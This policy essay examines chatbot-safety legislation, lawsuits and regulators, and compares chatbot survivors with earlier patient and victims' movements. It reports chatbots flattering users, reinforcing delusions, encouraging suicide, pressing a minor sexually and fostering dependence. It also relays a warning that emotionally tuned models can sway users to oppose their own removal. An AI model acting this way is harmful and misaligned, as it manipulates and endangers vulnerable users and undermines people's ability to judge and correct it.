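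The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0, and Senator Blumenthal thanked the parents who watched the vote. The bill would keep minors away from AI companions, require all companions to disclose that they are not human, and make it a crime to knowingly provide chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or push them toward suicide. But the committee's late changes mainly helped the bill's critics. Roll Call reported that an amendment narrowed the age checks and softened the criminal provision, which had previously covered chatbots that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors.

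Other senators have proposed alternatives. The CHATBOT Act relies partly on family accounts. In June 2026, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework. None of the three bills appears to have become law.

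A federal law could also undo what the families have won in the states. Congress can set a minimum and let states go further, as the GUARD Act would, or override state laws through preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Garcia and Matthew Raine spoke against preemption that September, after the states had already won that vote.

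President Donald Trump reopened the debate over state AI laws in December 2025, when he signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court and calling for a federal law to override them. He asked that the federal law leave child-safety rules in place. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft Senate bill that would override state AI laws. The bill would also legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. It is unclear whether the bill would spare state laws on children's chatbots.

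Such a bill could divide parents from adult survivors. Parents might lose the New York and California laws. Those laws barely protect adult survivors, who might gain from a duty of care that covered adults. Much would depend on whether injured users could sue under the bill.

Industry money also affects this fight. By October 2025, technology companies and their leaders had announced new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to oppose state and federal oversight. The parents can embarrass a legislator at a hearing, but they have no comparable way to fund a challenger. They have publicly opposed preemption, but there is little evidence that this changed a senator's vote.

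### Regulators and attorneys general

Regulators can act without a new law. In September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to provide information about their safety practices. The timing suggests the families' cases helped prompt the inquiry, though a leak of Meta's chatbot guidelines had also caused an outcry that August. It is unclear whether the commission has published findings or plans to sue anyone.

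In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character.AI and other developers. They listed reports from parents, such as a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old and pressing a 12-year-old girl toward a sexual encounter. They also asked for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" for users of all ages. They wanted companies to test for such outputs before release, notify any users exposed to them, and recall products they couldn't fix.

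The attorneys general's letter had no legal force, but it comes closer than any other official document to what adult survivors want. That doesn't show that survivors shaped it. The letter's examples of harm, such as fueling anger and urging impulsive action, repeat OpenAI's description of its faulty April 2025 update. The attorneys general may have found the company's public admission more useful than survivors' accounts.

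In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general had opened an investigation in April into whether ChatGPT had helped the suspect in the Florida State University shooting. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. All of these states but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, so concern about chatbots extends beyond the Democrats who run California and New York.

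The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite encouragement of suicide and violence, reinforcement of delusions, and bad medical and tax advice. The states also allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

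These suits resemble the families' cases but don't legally depend on them. The Raines have to prove that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Under consumer-protection law, a state can win by showing that a company misled the public about its product, without proving what caused a particular death. The states cite harm to users as examples, but also rely on whistleblowers and OpenAI's own statements. It is unclear how many of the examples come from families' lawsuits.

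The states also want more than the families do. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they seek financial penalties, changes to ChatGPT, and a ban on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values. They are following an approach that had recently succeeded against Meta. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were among the best in the industry, and that states should make policy for all AI companies, not just one. A separate group of 42 states, led by New York, is still investigating the company.

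### Outside the United States

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Unlike the eight American suits, this one concerns a single attack with known victims, whose families had already sued. The families probably helped make OpenAI's failure to warn the police a public issue, but a province has its own reasons to act after a mass shooting. The Human Line Project has briefed Canadian lawmakers, but no Canadian law appears to have resulted.

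British lawmakers wrote the Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly for social networks and search engines. In November 2024, the regulator, Ofcom, explained in a letter that the Act also covers some chatbots, including those that users create for others. The letter, published weeks after Garcia sued, mentioned the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Her case had therefore drawn a foreign regulator's attention, although it didn't change the Act.

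Survivors' groups had no obvious part in the European Union's AI Act or Australia's industry codes on chatbots. The EU adopted its Act in 2024, before most of the groups existed. The Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and it bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. That ban could in principle protect a delusional adult, but a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm. Australia's eSafety regulator registered its codes in September 2025. They require companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm content from children. Regulators outside the United States could often extend general rules to chatbots, so they had less need for a family to prompt a new bill.

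### Why children's bills pass more easily

California's SB 243 gives adults some protection because its rules on suicide apply to everyone. Adam's Law restricts flattery, the survivors' main complaint, but only in conversations with children. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked lawmakers to extend the bill to all users, but they didn't. Bauer-Kahan had said in 2025 that children deserved stronger protections but that "everyone deserves some level of protection".

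One reason is that lawmakers are used to restricting what children can have, as in Senator Blackburn's comparison with alcohol and tobacco. Courts also allow more limits on what minors may see. The committee's staff argued that an adult would probably face criminal or civil liability for saying to a child most of what the bill prohibits. A ban on flattering an adult has no such precedent, and judges have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies.

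Companies also give up less by accepting such laws. OpenAI could support Adam's Law while keeping a freer product for adults, who are most of its paying customers. A rule against sycophancy that covered all users would have changed the main product, and many #keep4o users would have opposed it. Parents also make more sympathetic witnesses than adults like Brooks, whom a hostile legislator could blame for believing a chatbot.

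### What records could show

Final vote counts are weak evidence of the families' influence, because almost nobody voted against these bills. SB 243 needed 41 votes in the Assembly and passed 59 to 1. The families changed that result only if at least 19 of the 59 supporters would otherwise have withheld their votes. Better evidence would be notes from members who changed their minds, or the bill managers' counts of expected votes from before and after Garcia testified.

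To find out who shaped the text, researchers would need dated drafts and the emails sent with them. If Garcia's lawyers or Common Sense Media had sent Padilla a clause that later appeared in the bill, their influence would be clear. Emails from before the September 4 amendments could show who asked for each exemption and whether anyone consulted Garcia before lawmakers dropped the audits. Newsom's files on AB 1064 could show whether he had decided to veto it before the trade groups wrote to him, and what his staff thought of the Raines' letter.

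Many of these papers may stay private. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts preliminary drafts and members' correspondence, and the federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to Congress. But the families and their lawyers have copies of whatever they sent and could publish them.

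## Whose experience counts as expertise? Earlier patient movements compared

Legislators have heard from bereaved parents mainly as witnesses and have negotiated the wording of laws mostly with companies and professional advocates. A parent or survivor could object that nobody else in the negotiations has lived through the harm. A company could answer that being hurt by a product doesn't teach anyone how it works or how to make it safer. Patients had the same argument with doctors long before chatbots existed, and some won. They gained what is called lay expertise, which is knowledge that people without professional credentials acquire from experience and study, and that professionals come to accept.

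### What having been harmed teaches

Some of the best arguments for patients' authority come from people with long COVID, who stay ill for months after an infection. McCorkell, Assaf and colleagues (2021), in *Patient-Led Research Collaborative*, point out that no degree gives a person experience of an illness, and that researchers who leave patients out of their decisions often study questions patients don't care about. The five met in an online support group and ran their own survey in spring 2020. It showed that people had many symptoms besides fever, cough and shortness of breath, so a clinic that tested only people with all three would miss some cases.

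Chatbot survivors have useful knowledge too. Several know what finally made them doubt their delusion, such as a second chatbot's answer or a stranger's story on television. That knowledge could help anyone designing a warning for people in an AI delusion.

Survivors can't observe whether they would have stayed well without the chatbot. A remedy also affects users who say the same chatbot helped them. Popular pressure can also get weak research past expert review. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) describes a 1992 Lyme disease conference whose organizers reinstated several rejected presentations because patients' support groups demanded it. One annoyed member of the program committee said that "nonscience doesn't belong at a scientific meeting".

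These objections are strongest when survivors explain the cause of their illness, and much weaker when they describe what happened or judge whether a proposed safeguard would have reached them in time. Allan Brooks can say without medical training that he would have ignored a notice that ChatGPT was not human, because he already knew that. But he would need evidence about other people to explain why he became delusional.

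### From injury to lawsuit

A person can be injured without knowing it, or know it and blame nobody. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path to a dispute into naming, blaming and claiming. Naming is recognizing that an experience was injurious. Blaming is holding somebody else at fault and believing that something could be done about it. Claiming is asking for a remedy from whoever is responsible. If they refuse all or part of it, the claim becomes a dispute.

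Their example is asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only when they began to see their trouble breathing as a problem. A worker who then held his employer or the insulation's manufacturer responsible had moved from naming to blaming.

Brooks took all three steps within a few months. He believed in his discoveries at first, and began to see an injury only as the delusion collapsed. The shame he describes suggests that he partly blamed his own foolishness, but he came to hold OpenAI responsible, and in November 2025 he made his claim by suing. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide people toward real-world support, Harrison Dupré reported. It did not offer him what he wanted, so the claim became a dispute.

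Brooks had help from others. Etienne Brisson's online form showed him that someone was looking for cases like his. Felstiner and colleagues warn that asking people about symptoms can change how they see their condition, and even the condition itself. The form may have helped some people recognize an injury and may have suggested one to others.

The steps don't always run in order. Hammerslev's *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases* draws on 572 articles that use or cite the framework and describes how people can go back and forth between steps. For instance, someone who talks to a lawyer may start to see a company's mistake as bad faith. A researcher could check whether this happened to Brooks by comparing what he wrote just after his delusion collapsed with what his lawyers later wrote in his complaint.

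The framework has trouble with AI delusions because it defines an injurious experience as one that the person dislikes or regrets. By that standard, someone who is still happily convinced of a false discovery has no injury. A relative may correctly name the injury for them, but could also mistake a harmless attachment for an illness. A chest scan can reveal lung disease in a worker who feels well, but no similar test exists for an AI delusion.

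The parents want Congress to strengthen the right to sue. Felstiner and colleagues argue that most injuries never lead to a claim, so making courts easier to use mainly helps people who have already recognized their injury and blamed someone. A person in the middle of a delusion has done neither, and would get more from a safeguard that works without a complaint or from a relative who notices the delusion.

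### How AIDS activists won a say in drug trials

In the mid-1980s, Americans with AIDS demanded faster approval of experimental drugs and set up "buyers clubs" to import unproven ones. They soon realized there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for many of the trials. Groups such as ACT UP could bring more than 1,000 demonstrators to a federal agency's headquarters. That made officials listen, but the activists also had to persuade scientists. Epstein identifies four ways they did it.

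AIDS activists first learned the language of the field. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first talk to researchers was so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it, but he later considered Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

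The activists also established themselves as the representatives of patients who might join a trial. Researchers needed those patients to enroll and follow the rules, so they had to deal with the activists.

Early trials had enrolled mostly middle-class white men, and activists objected on both moral and scientific grounds. They said it was unfair to exclude women, minorities and people who injected drugs, and that results from such a narrow group might not hold for everyone who would take the drug. Researchers who wanted to keep the old rules had to answer both arguments.

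Finally, the activists took sides in a debate scientists were already having. Some researchers preferred "fastidious" trials, with similar patients and as few complications as possible, while others preferred "pragmatic" trials that resembled ordinary medical practice. Terry Sutton wanted to join a trial of a drug that might save his sight, but researchers excluded him because he had already taken another drug for the same condition. Activists argued that such strict rules backfired because desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines during them.

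Researchers changed their trials to accept a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines at the same time. Activists became voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug research, and their campaigning helped widen the definition of AIDS to include conditions that affect women. They never had final authority over the science, though, and the most expert activists grew distant from the rest. One former activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists."

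### Could chatbot survivors do the same?

The bereaved parents, by contrast, have so far relied on lawyers, psychologists and Common Sense Media's testers for technical arguments. Megan Garcia and Mandi Furniss both told senators in writing that they were parents, not experts. Epstein distinguishes movements that bring in experts to speak for them from movements whose members become experts. Bringing in experts has worked well for the parents in Congress, where a parent's story is persuasive by itself. It may work less well when lobbyists are rewriting a definition and the parents need to judge quickly what they would lose.

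The Human Line Project has moved a little closer to the activists' approach. Brisson is one of eight co-authors on *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, the study of 185 reports. He supplied and organized data, while others did the analysis and wrote the paper. His organization also provided an unpublished dataset for *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026). Academics need the group's members for this research, much as AIDS researchers needed patients.

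OpenAI doesn't need survivors' help because it has conversations from hundreds of millions of people and can test a new model on its users without asking a support group to find volunteers. This probably helps explain why survivors have gained a role in university research but not at the company.

Survivors could still use the activists' other methods. Giving independent researchers access to company data would be fair to people who say they were injured and would also produce better research. Survivors could also join the existing debate about whether testing single replies is enough to show that a chatbot is safe. Their logs, which run for weeks, are good evidence for the researchers who want tests of long conversations.

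### Former psychiatric patients and the relatives who spoke for them

Former psychiatric patients went further and rejected the experts. From 1970 they formed groups with names like the Insane Liberation Front, and many called themselves survivors, meaning they had survived psychiatry. Chamberlin, a former patient herself, writes in *The Ex-Patients' Movement* that when patients compared their lives, they saw a pattern of mistreatment in what doctors had told them were personal problems. Most groups came to exclude anyone who had not been a patient. She says mixed groups had almost always come under the control of their few non-patient members and dropped their more radical aims.

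By her standard, the Human Line Project is a mixed group led by a relative. Its members also compare stories to find a pattern, but the survivors' separate channel exists mainly to spare relatives' feelings. Most chatbot survivors who speak publicly want doctors to believe them and to learn how to treat people like them, and are not hostile to psychiatry.

Parents were often the ex-patients' fiercest rivals. A few families founded the National Alliance for the Mentally Ill (NAMI) in Wisconsin in 1979, and by 1999 it had 208,000 members, according to the US Surgeon General's *Overview of Consumer and Family Movements*. The parents resented hospitals for discharging adult children into their care without preparing the families, and psychiatrists for blaming schizophrenia on cold mothers. NAMI responded by stressing the biology of mental illness. Some people also blame the parents who sue chatbot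 companies, but these parents point to a product's design rather than to biology.

Earley recalled in *The Changing Face of NAMI* (2013) that ex-patients objected most to NAMI's support for involuntary treatment, and that some critics spoke bitterly of the "NAMI Mommies". NAMI later admitted more patients, and by 1998 they made up over 20% of its members and held four of the 16 seats on its board, according to *A Family Advocate's Reply* (1998). Relatives and others still had a large majority.

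Chatbot groups could split in the same way. Brisson's family called the police, and his uncle then spent weeks in hospital under a court order. A relative may remember that as a rescue and a patient may remember it as a violation, although nothing suggests that Brisson's uncle sees it that way. When NAMI was new, Chamberlin wrote that federal officials should ask it what families thought, and ask groups run by ex-patients what patients wanted. Lawmakers could apply her rule to chatbots by asking parents what an alert about their child should contain, and asking people who have been through a crisis, including teenagers, whether they would have kept talking to the chatbot if they had known an alert was possible. Parents would still have to speak for children who died.

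The ex-patients' victories were limited. Seven patients at Boston State Hospital sued in 1975 and won a right to refuse psychiatric drugs in Massachusetts, but Chamberlin complained that most patients whose refusals went to a hearing still had to take them. A federal law later required states that wanted certain grants to include patients and relatives on mental health planning councils. *The patient as a policy factor* argues that officials' growing interest in patients largely resulted from upheaval in the mental health system rather than causing it. *From outsiders to insiders* adds that governments were cutting services and looking for cheap solutions. If so, a movement's influence may depend as much on an institution's troubles as on the quality of the movement's arguments. OpenAI faces many lawsuits but, unlike those governments, is not looking for a cheaper way to run its service.

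### Long COVID: a name, a survey and no test

People with long COVID won recognition much faster. *How and why patients made Long Covid* (Callard and Perego, 2021), written by two patients who took part, describes how it happened. Perego, who works at an archaeology institute, first used the hashtag #LongCovid on May 20, 2020. That month, a World Health Organization official said there was very little evidence of persistent illness. By August 21, the organization's head was meeting patient advocates.

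Some of the patients were doctors, which helped. Paul Garner, a professor of infectious diseases, described his seven weeks of illness in the *British Medical Journal*, and other patients took his article to their appointments as proof that their symptoms were real. It is unclear whether any psychiatrist or AI researcher has described their own AI delusion in this way. Such an account might persuade more of their colleagues than another support group could.

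The patients also did their own research. McCorkell's team published its first report, based on 640 responses, nine days after it began the analysis. For a second survey, Davis, Assaf and colleagues (2021) asked 3,762 people in 56 countries about 203 symptoms (*Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort*). Only 1,020 of them had ever tested positive for the virus, but their symptoms were much the same as the others', apart from loss of smell and taste.

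Davis and colleagues think many of the negative results came from testing too late. People who tested negative on a diagnostic test had typically taken it 43 days after falling ill, compared with six days for those who tested positive. That explanation is plausible, but members of the same support groups may also come to describe their illnesses in similar terms, and chatbot survivors may do the same.

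More than 91% of respondents took over 35 weeks to recover or had not recovered. That figure can't be applied to everyone who catches COVID, because the researchers excluded anyone who had been ill for 28 days or less and recruited through support groups, which people who feel well have less reason to visit. The researchers acknowledged these limits and urged caution. The survey identified symptoms very well but was a poor measure of how common they were. The 185 chatbot reports are likewise useful for identifying harms but not for estimating how common they are. However, patients designed and analyzed the long COVID survey themselves, and no chatbot survivors appear to have run a comparable study.

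Recognition gave long COVID patients some lasting influence. The NIH proposed in 2021 to involve them in running its main study of the illness, according to *Community Engagement in Long Covid*. Some now work as paid advisers to that study and to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as the declarations in *Recommended long COVID outcome measures and their implications for clinical trial design* show. But this influence hasn't produced a cure. *Towards biology-informed therapies for long COVID* reported in May 2026 that there was still no broadly effective approved treatment, and *Blood biomarkers of long COVID* confirmed that there was still no diagnostic blood marker.

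### Good records, poor access to data

The table compares the four groups on the points that most affected whether others believed them.

| | People with AIDS | Former psychiatric patients | People with long COVID | Chatbot survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological marker | HIV antibody test from 1985 | None | None that can diagnose it | None |
| Stigma | Prejudice about gay men, sex and drug use | Others dismissed their views as irrational | Doctors often blamed anxiety | Shame at having believed a chatbot |
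| Numbers | A small core that could summon large crowds | Millions, but few in organizations | Thousands in support groups within months | About 400 in the main group, including relatives |
| Access to data | A say in trials through committee seats | Mostly their own accounts | Their own surveys and an independent symptom app | Their own chat logs, while companies hold the rest |
| Allies in medicine | Community doctors and some researchers | Few, partly by choice | Doctors who were ill themselves | Psychiatrists who study their cases |
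| Who speaks | Mostly white, middle-class gay men | Ex-patients, in competition with relatives | Patients, many of them women | Survivors, relatives, bereaved parents and lawyers |

Chat logs give survivors a major advantage over earlier psychiatric patients because they record every word that both sides typed. A patient in 1975 usually had to argue against notes written by hospital staff. Moore and colleagues say they interviewed many of the people whose logs they studied, and that the interviews matched the logs. This is good evidence that these survivors describe their conversations accurately.

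A chat log records a user's exposure in great detail, like a complete record of every pill a patient took, but it doesn't show the effect of that exposure. An HIV test, by contrast, detects the virus that causes AIDS. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing these logs with the conversations of users who stayed well, but the companies hold those conversations.

Long COVID patients were luckier here because an independent app was tracking the symptoms of large numbers of people. When the app's researchers estimated that one in 20 patients had long-lasting symptoms, and later one in ten, patients turned the estimates into the hashtags #Covid1in20 and #Covid1in10. The closest equivalent for survivors is OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI, which Brooks is suing, can decide whether to publish another.

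The survivors' archive is worth protecting because, as Callard and Perego warn, researchers have exploited patients' data before. The Human Line Project passed logs to Moore's team only with each person's consent. It could ask for more in return, such as a role for survivors in choosing what researchers study.

### Who most resembles the AIDS activists?

AIDS activists first organized to get a product, not to have one withdrawn. One of them, Martin Delaney, had been cured in a drug trial that also damaged the nerves in his feet. Researchers stopped the trial because of the side effects, but he considered the cure a fair trade for the nerve damage. He wanted patients, not doctors, to decide which risks were worth taking, according to Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*.

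The #keep4o users are closer to the AIDS activists in this respect. They wanted access to GPT-4o and offered to sign a waiver accepting the risk. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote in a post that Lai collected. Wu classed 5,566 of their posts, almost a tenth of those with enough content to sort, as mainly about user rights and how companies govern AI. Survivors and parents who want a risky product withdrawn are closer to the FDA officials whom AIDS activists called paternalistic.

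But GPT-4o's users were in a less desperate situation. Many people with AIDS expected to die without a new drug, while GPT-4o's users could turn to other chatbots, even if they found them worse. AIDS activists also wanted researchers to test the drugs, and many patients joined the trials. The #keep4o movement has surveyed its supporters, but its main demand is access to GPT-4o.

The hardest difference to judge is that a chatbot may influence what its users think of it, for example by flattering them, which an HIV drug can't do. Keeman and Keeman cite a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. During his delusion, Brooks would have spoken enthusiastically in favor of ChatGPT.

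Former psychiatric patients would recognize that argument, because others used a version of it to silence them. In New Politics' *Still fighting*, Chamberlin summed up the usual attitude as "If you're mentally ill, what do you know?" It would be fairer to judge happy users of GPT-4o by evidence other than their praise, such as whether they are sleeping, working and seeing friends as much as before.

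The AIDS activists eventually gained a place inside public agencies that shared their goal, which neither chatbot group has. Activists and NIH scientists argued bitterly about trials, but both wanted a drug that worked. Some leading activists came to favor the stricter trials they had once attacked, because after years of taking disputed drugs they needed to know which ones helped. OpenAI, by contrast, is a private company defending itself in court, and it has reason to fear what a strict test of its product might show.

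## Do rules won by victims' campaigns protect people? Earlier campaigns compared

A campaign can win a rule that protects nobody, or one that protects some people but harms others. Most chatbot laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but researchers have had decades to study some older rules that victims and their families won. This section compares four American campaigns, ranging from one about drunk driving, where nobody disputed the cause of the harm, to one about a vaccine, where genetic tests later pointed to a different cause in many cases.

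### Drunk driving: a known cause and countable deaths

In May 1980, a drunk driver killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner in a California suburb. He had a record of drunk driving and was out on bail over another hit-and-run. Her mother, Candy Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) that year. The group wanted tougher penalties and lobbied for a federal law that President Ronald Reagan signed in July 1984. Under that law, states that let people under 21 buy alcohol lost part of their federal highway money. By 1988 every state had complied.

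It was well known that drunk drivers killed people, and lawmakers also had good evidence that a higher drinking age would reduce crashes among young drivers. In the early 1970s, 29 states lowered their drinking ages, and studies found more crashes among young drivers afterward. When some states raised the age again from 1976, those crashes fell. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that had changed the law with those that hadn't.

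Later studies mostly support the drinking-age law. A 2001 review by Ruth Shults and colleagues found that raising the drinking age typically cut crashes among the affected age groups by about 16%. In 2009, the economists Christopher Carpenter and Carlos Dobkin found that the death rate jumps by about 9% when Americans turn 21, partly because of car crashes. But Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum found, also in 2009, that the benefit came from states that had raised the age before Congress pushed them to. If they are right, the federal law achieved much less than the earlier state laws.

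A drinking age of 21 could not have saved Cari Lightner, because the man who killed her was more than twice that age. Chatbot laws for minors likewise would not have protected Allan Brooks, who was an adult. The drinking age also restricts millions of 18- to 20-year-olds who would never drive drunk. In 2008, more than 100 college presidents called for a debate about the drinking age, and many argued that it had led students to hide their drinking.

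### Antidepressants: the closest match

The families who went to the FDA in 2004 had difficulty proving that antidepressants had harmed their children, and chatbot plaintiffs face a similar problem. The children had taken the drugs because they were already ill, and depression can lead to suicide on its own. An FDA committee had heard similar accounts about Prozac in 1991 and found no credible evidence that the drug caused suicide.

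British regulators reopened the question in 2003, when they warned against giving paroxetine to depressed patients under 18. The FDA then held hearings in February and September 2004. Tom Woodward testified at the February hearing that his 17-year-old daughter, Julie, had died a week after she began taking Zoloft.

The FDA could check such accounts against randomized trials, which no one studying chatbots today can do. It pooled 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients. *Suicide in pediatrics* reports that about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians* gives the relative risk as 1.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.28 to 2.98. The drugs therefore appeared to increase the risk by somewhere between 28% and 198%.

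No patient in the trials died by suicide, but the trials were too small and short to show whether the drugs caused deaths. If depressed teenagers died by suicide at a rate of 100 per 100,000 a year, roughly ten times the general population's rate, fewer than one death would be expected among 4,400 patients followed for two months.

The trials also had serious flaws. *Antidepressant Prescriptions in Children and Adolescents* (Hengartner, 2020) says that drug companies paid for most of them, left many unpublished and misreported how often patients became suicidal. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, paroxetine's maker, for concealing unfavorable results. The company settled within three months for $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its trials.

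The FDA's advisers voted 15 to 8 for a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, and the agency ordered one on October 15, 2004. In 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25. The families had kept raising the question, but the British decision and the trial figures probably influenced the committee more.

The FDA left the drugs on the market but advised doctors to watch young patients closely, ideally seeing them every week for the first month. A 2008 study by Elaine Morrato and colleagues found that doctors did not see these patients more often after the warning. But many doctors did prescribe less, which the FDA had not asked them to do.

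Critics say the warning led to deaths. *The FDA “Black Box” Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* reports that antidepressant prescriptions fell by nearly 50%, especially for children and adolescents, and diagnoses of major depression by almost 40%. Psychotherapy did not increase to compensate. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* attributes an increase in completed suicides to the warning.

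The size of the fall in treatment depends on the comparison. If doctors wrote 100 prescriptions before a warning and 90 after it, but would have written 120 had the earlier trend continued, prescriptions fell 10% from the earlier level and 25% against the trend. In 2014, Christine Lu and colleagues compared records from 11 health plans against the earlier trend and found a 31% fall in treatment among adolescents. They also found a 22% rise in a type of hospital record that they treated as a sign of suicide attempts, but no change in deaths. Other researchers objected that these records were a poor measure of attempts.

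The best-known claim about deaths came from Robert Gibbons and colleagues in 2007. They linked a 22% fall in prescriptions for young Americans to a 14% rise in youth suicides from 2003 to 2004. But most of the fall in prescriptions came in 2005, after suicides had risen, so it can't have caused the rise.

*Duty to Warn* (Spielmans and colleagues, 2020) defends the warning. It points out that Gibbons later accepted that the large increase in teenage suicides he had predicted never came. He replied that what mattered was whether the most severely ill children were still getting treatment. Spielmans and colleagues think a national survey from 2000 to 2011, in which parents rated how impaired their children were, answers that concern. The Australian paper adds that youth suicide rose in Australia while doctors were prescribing more antidepressants to young people. Many other things also changed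 in those years, so these trends do not prove that the warning was harmless.

Wayne Goodman, who chaired the committee that recommended the warning, praised Spielmans's paper in a commentary with Storch but acknowledged that most of the data were correlational (Goodman and Storch, 2020). In 2024, Stephen Soumerai, a critic of the warnings, and his colleagues reviewed the 11 studies they considered best designed and concluded that the warnings had reduced care and had probably led to more suicides.

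The evidence that antidepressants made some young people suicidal is stronger than the evidence that the FDA's warning caused any deaths, because only the first comes from randomized trials. The warning probably reduced treatment, at least for several years. The FDA issued it nationwide at once, so researchers couldn't compare states with and without it.

### The whooping-cough vaccine: compensation before certainty

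In April 1982, a Washington television station broadcast a documentary about children with severe brain damage whose parents blamed the whooping-cough part of the DTP vaccine. Parents who met through the program formed Dissatisfied Parents Together. They wanted a safer vaccine, better information for families and compensation for injured children.

A large British study estimated in 1981 that the whooping cough vaccine caused lasting brain damage about once in 310,000 injections, but this estimate was based on only a few children. Babies also received the vaccine at the age when some severe seizure disorders first appear, so a few would have fallen ill soon after an injection by coincidence.

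Juries and manufacturers had to make decisions before better studies were available. DTP lawsuits rose from nine in 1978–1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine. Congress feared shortages and in 1986 passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, which created a no-fault compensation program. Families in a no-fault program don't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the product was defective.

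The program began taking claims in October 1988. A family files against the government, not the manufacturer, and special officials of a federal court decide the claim. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination in which each must begin. If a child's injury fits the table, the officials presume that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Families can still try to prove causation for injuries that don't fit. A vaccine tax funds the awards, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The program usually pays the family's lawyers even if the claim fails. It has paid more than $5 billion for injuries linked to all the vaccines it covers.

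Twenty years after the law passed, Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been blamed on whooping-cough vaccination. Eleven had mutations in SCN1A, a gene that affects how nerve cells fire. Such mutations cause Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy that starts in infancy. A related study in 2010 looked at 40 children with Dravet syndrome. Those whose first seizure came soon after vaccination had it about eight weeks earlier than the others, but their later development was no worse. The vaccine may have set off their first seizure without changing the course of the illness. Researchers have to consider the same possibility when someone becomes psychotic while using a chatbot.

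The parents had been mistaken about the cause in many cases, but some of what they won was still useful. The law required doctors to report suspected reactions, and during the 1990s a vaccine that caused fewer fevers replaced the old one. The new vaccine's protection fades sooner, though, which has contributed to later outbreaks of whooping cough. The scare did more harm in Britain, where vaccination fell from about 80% of children to about 30% in the 1970s and epidemics with more than 100,000 cases followed. American vaccination rates stayed much higher, partly because schools required the vaccine.

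### Social media: verdicts and settlements while Congress waits

Since 2022, parents who blame social media for a child's death have lobbied for the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would give platforms a duty of care to guard against harms such as eating disorders. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. In February 2026, campaigners put up a memorial in Los Angeles that showed pictures of 50 dead children on giant smartphones (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026).

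That June, the House passed its own package 267 to 117 but left out the duty of care (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved the senators' bill, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

Scientists also disagree about whether social media causes harm. The US National Academies concluded in 2023 that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The cause can be clearer in individual cases. A British coroner found in 2022 that online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell "in a more than minimal way". Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks and found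 a small improvement in well-being. This is evidence of a causal effect, but the experiment did not study teenagers or deaths.

Courts moved faster than Congress. In a Los Angeles test case, a young woman known as K.G.M. testified that a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable and awarded $6 million. In March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken state law thousands of times and set a $375 million penalty. AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reported that the judge later ordered another $567 million. He also ordered restrictions on AI chatbots and a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18.

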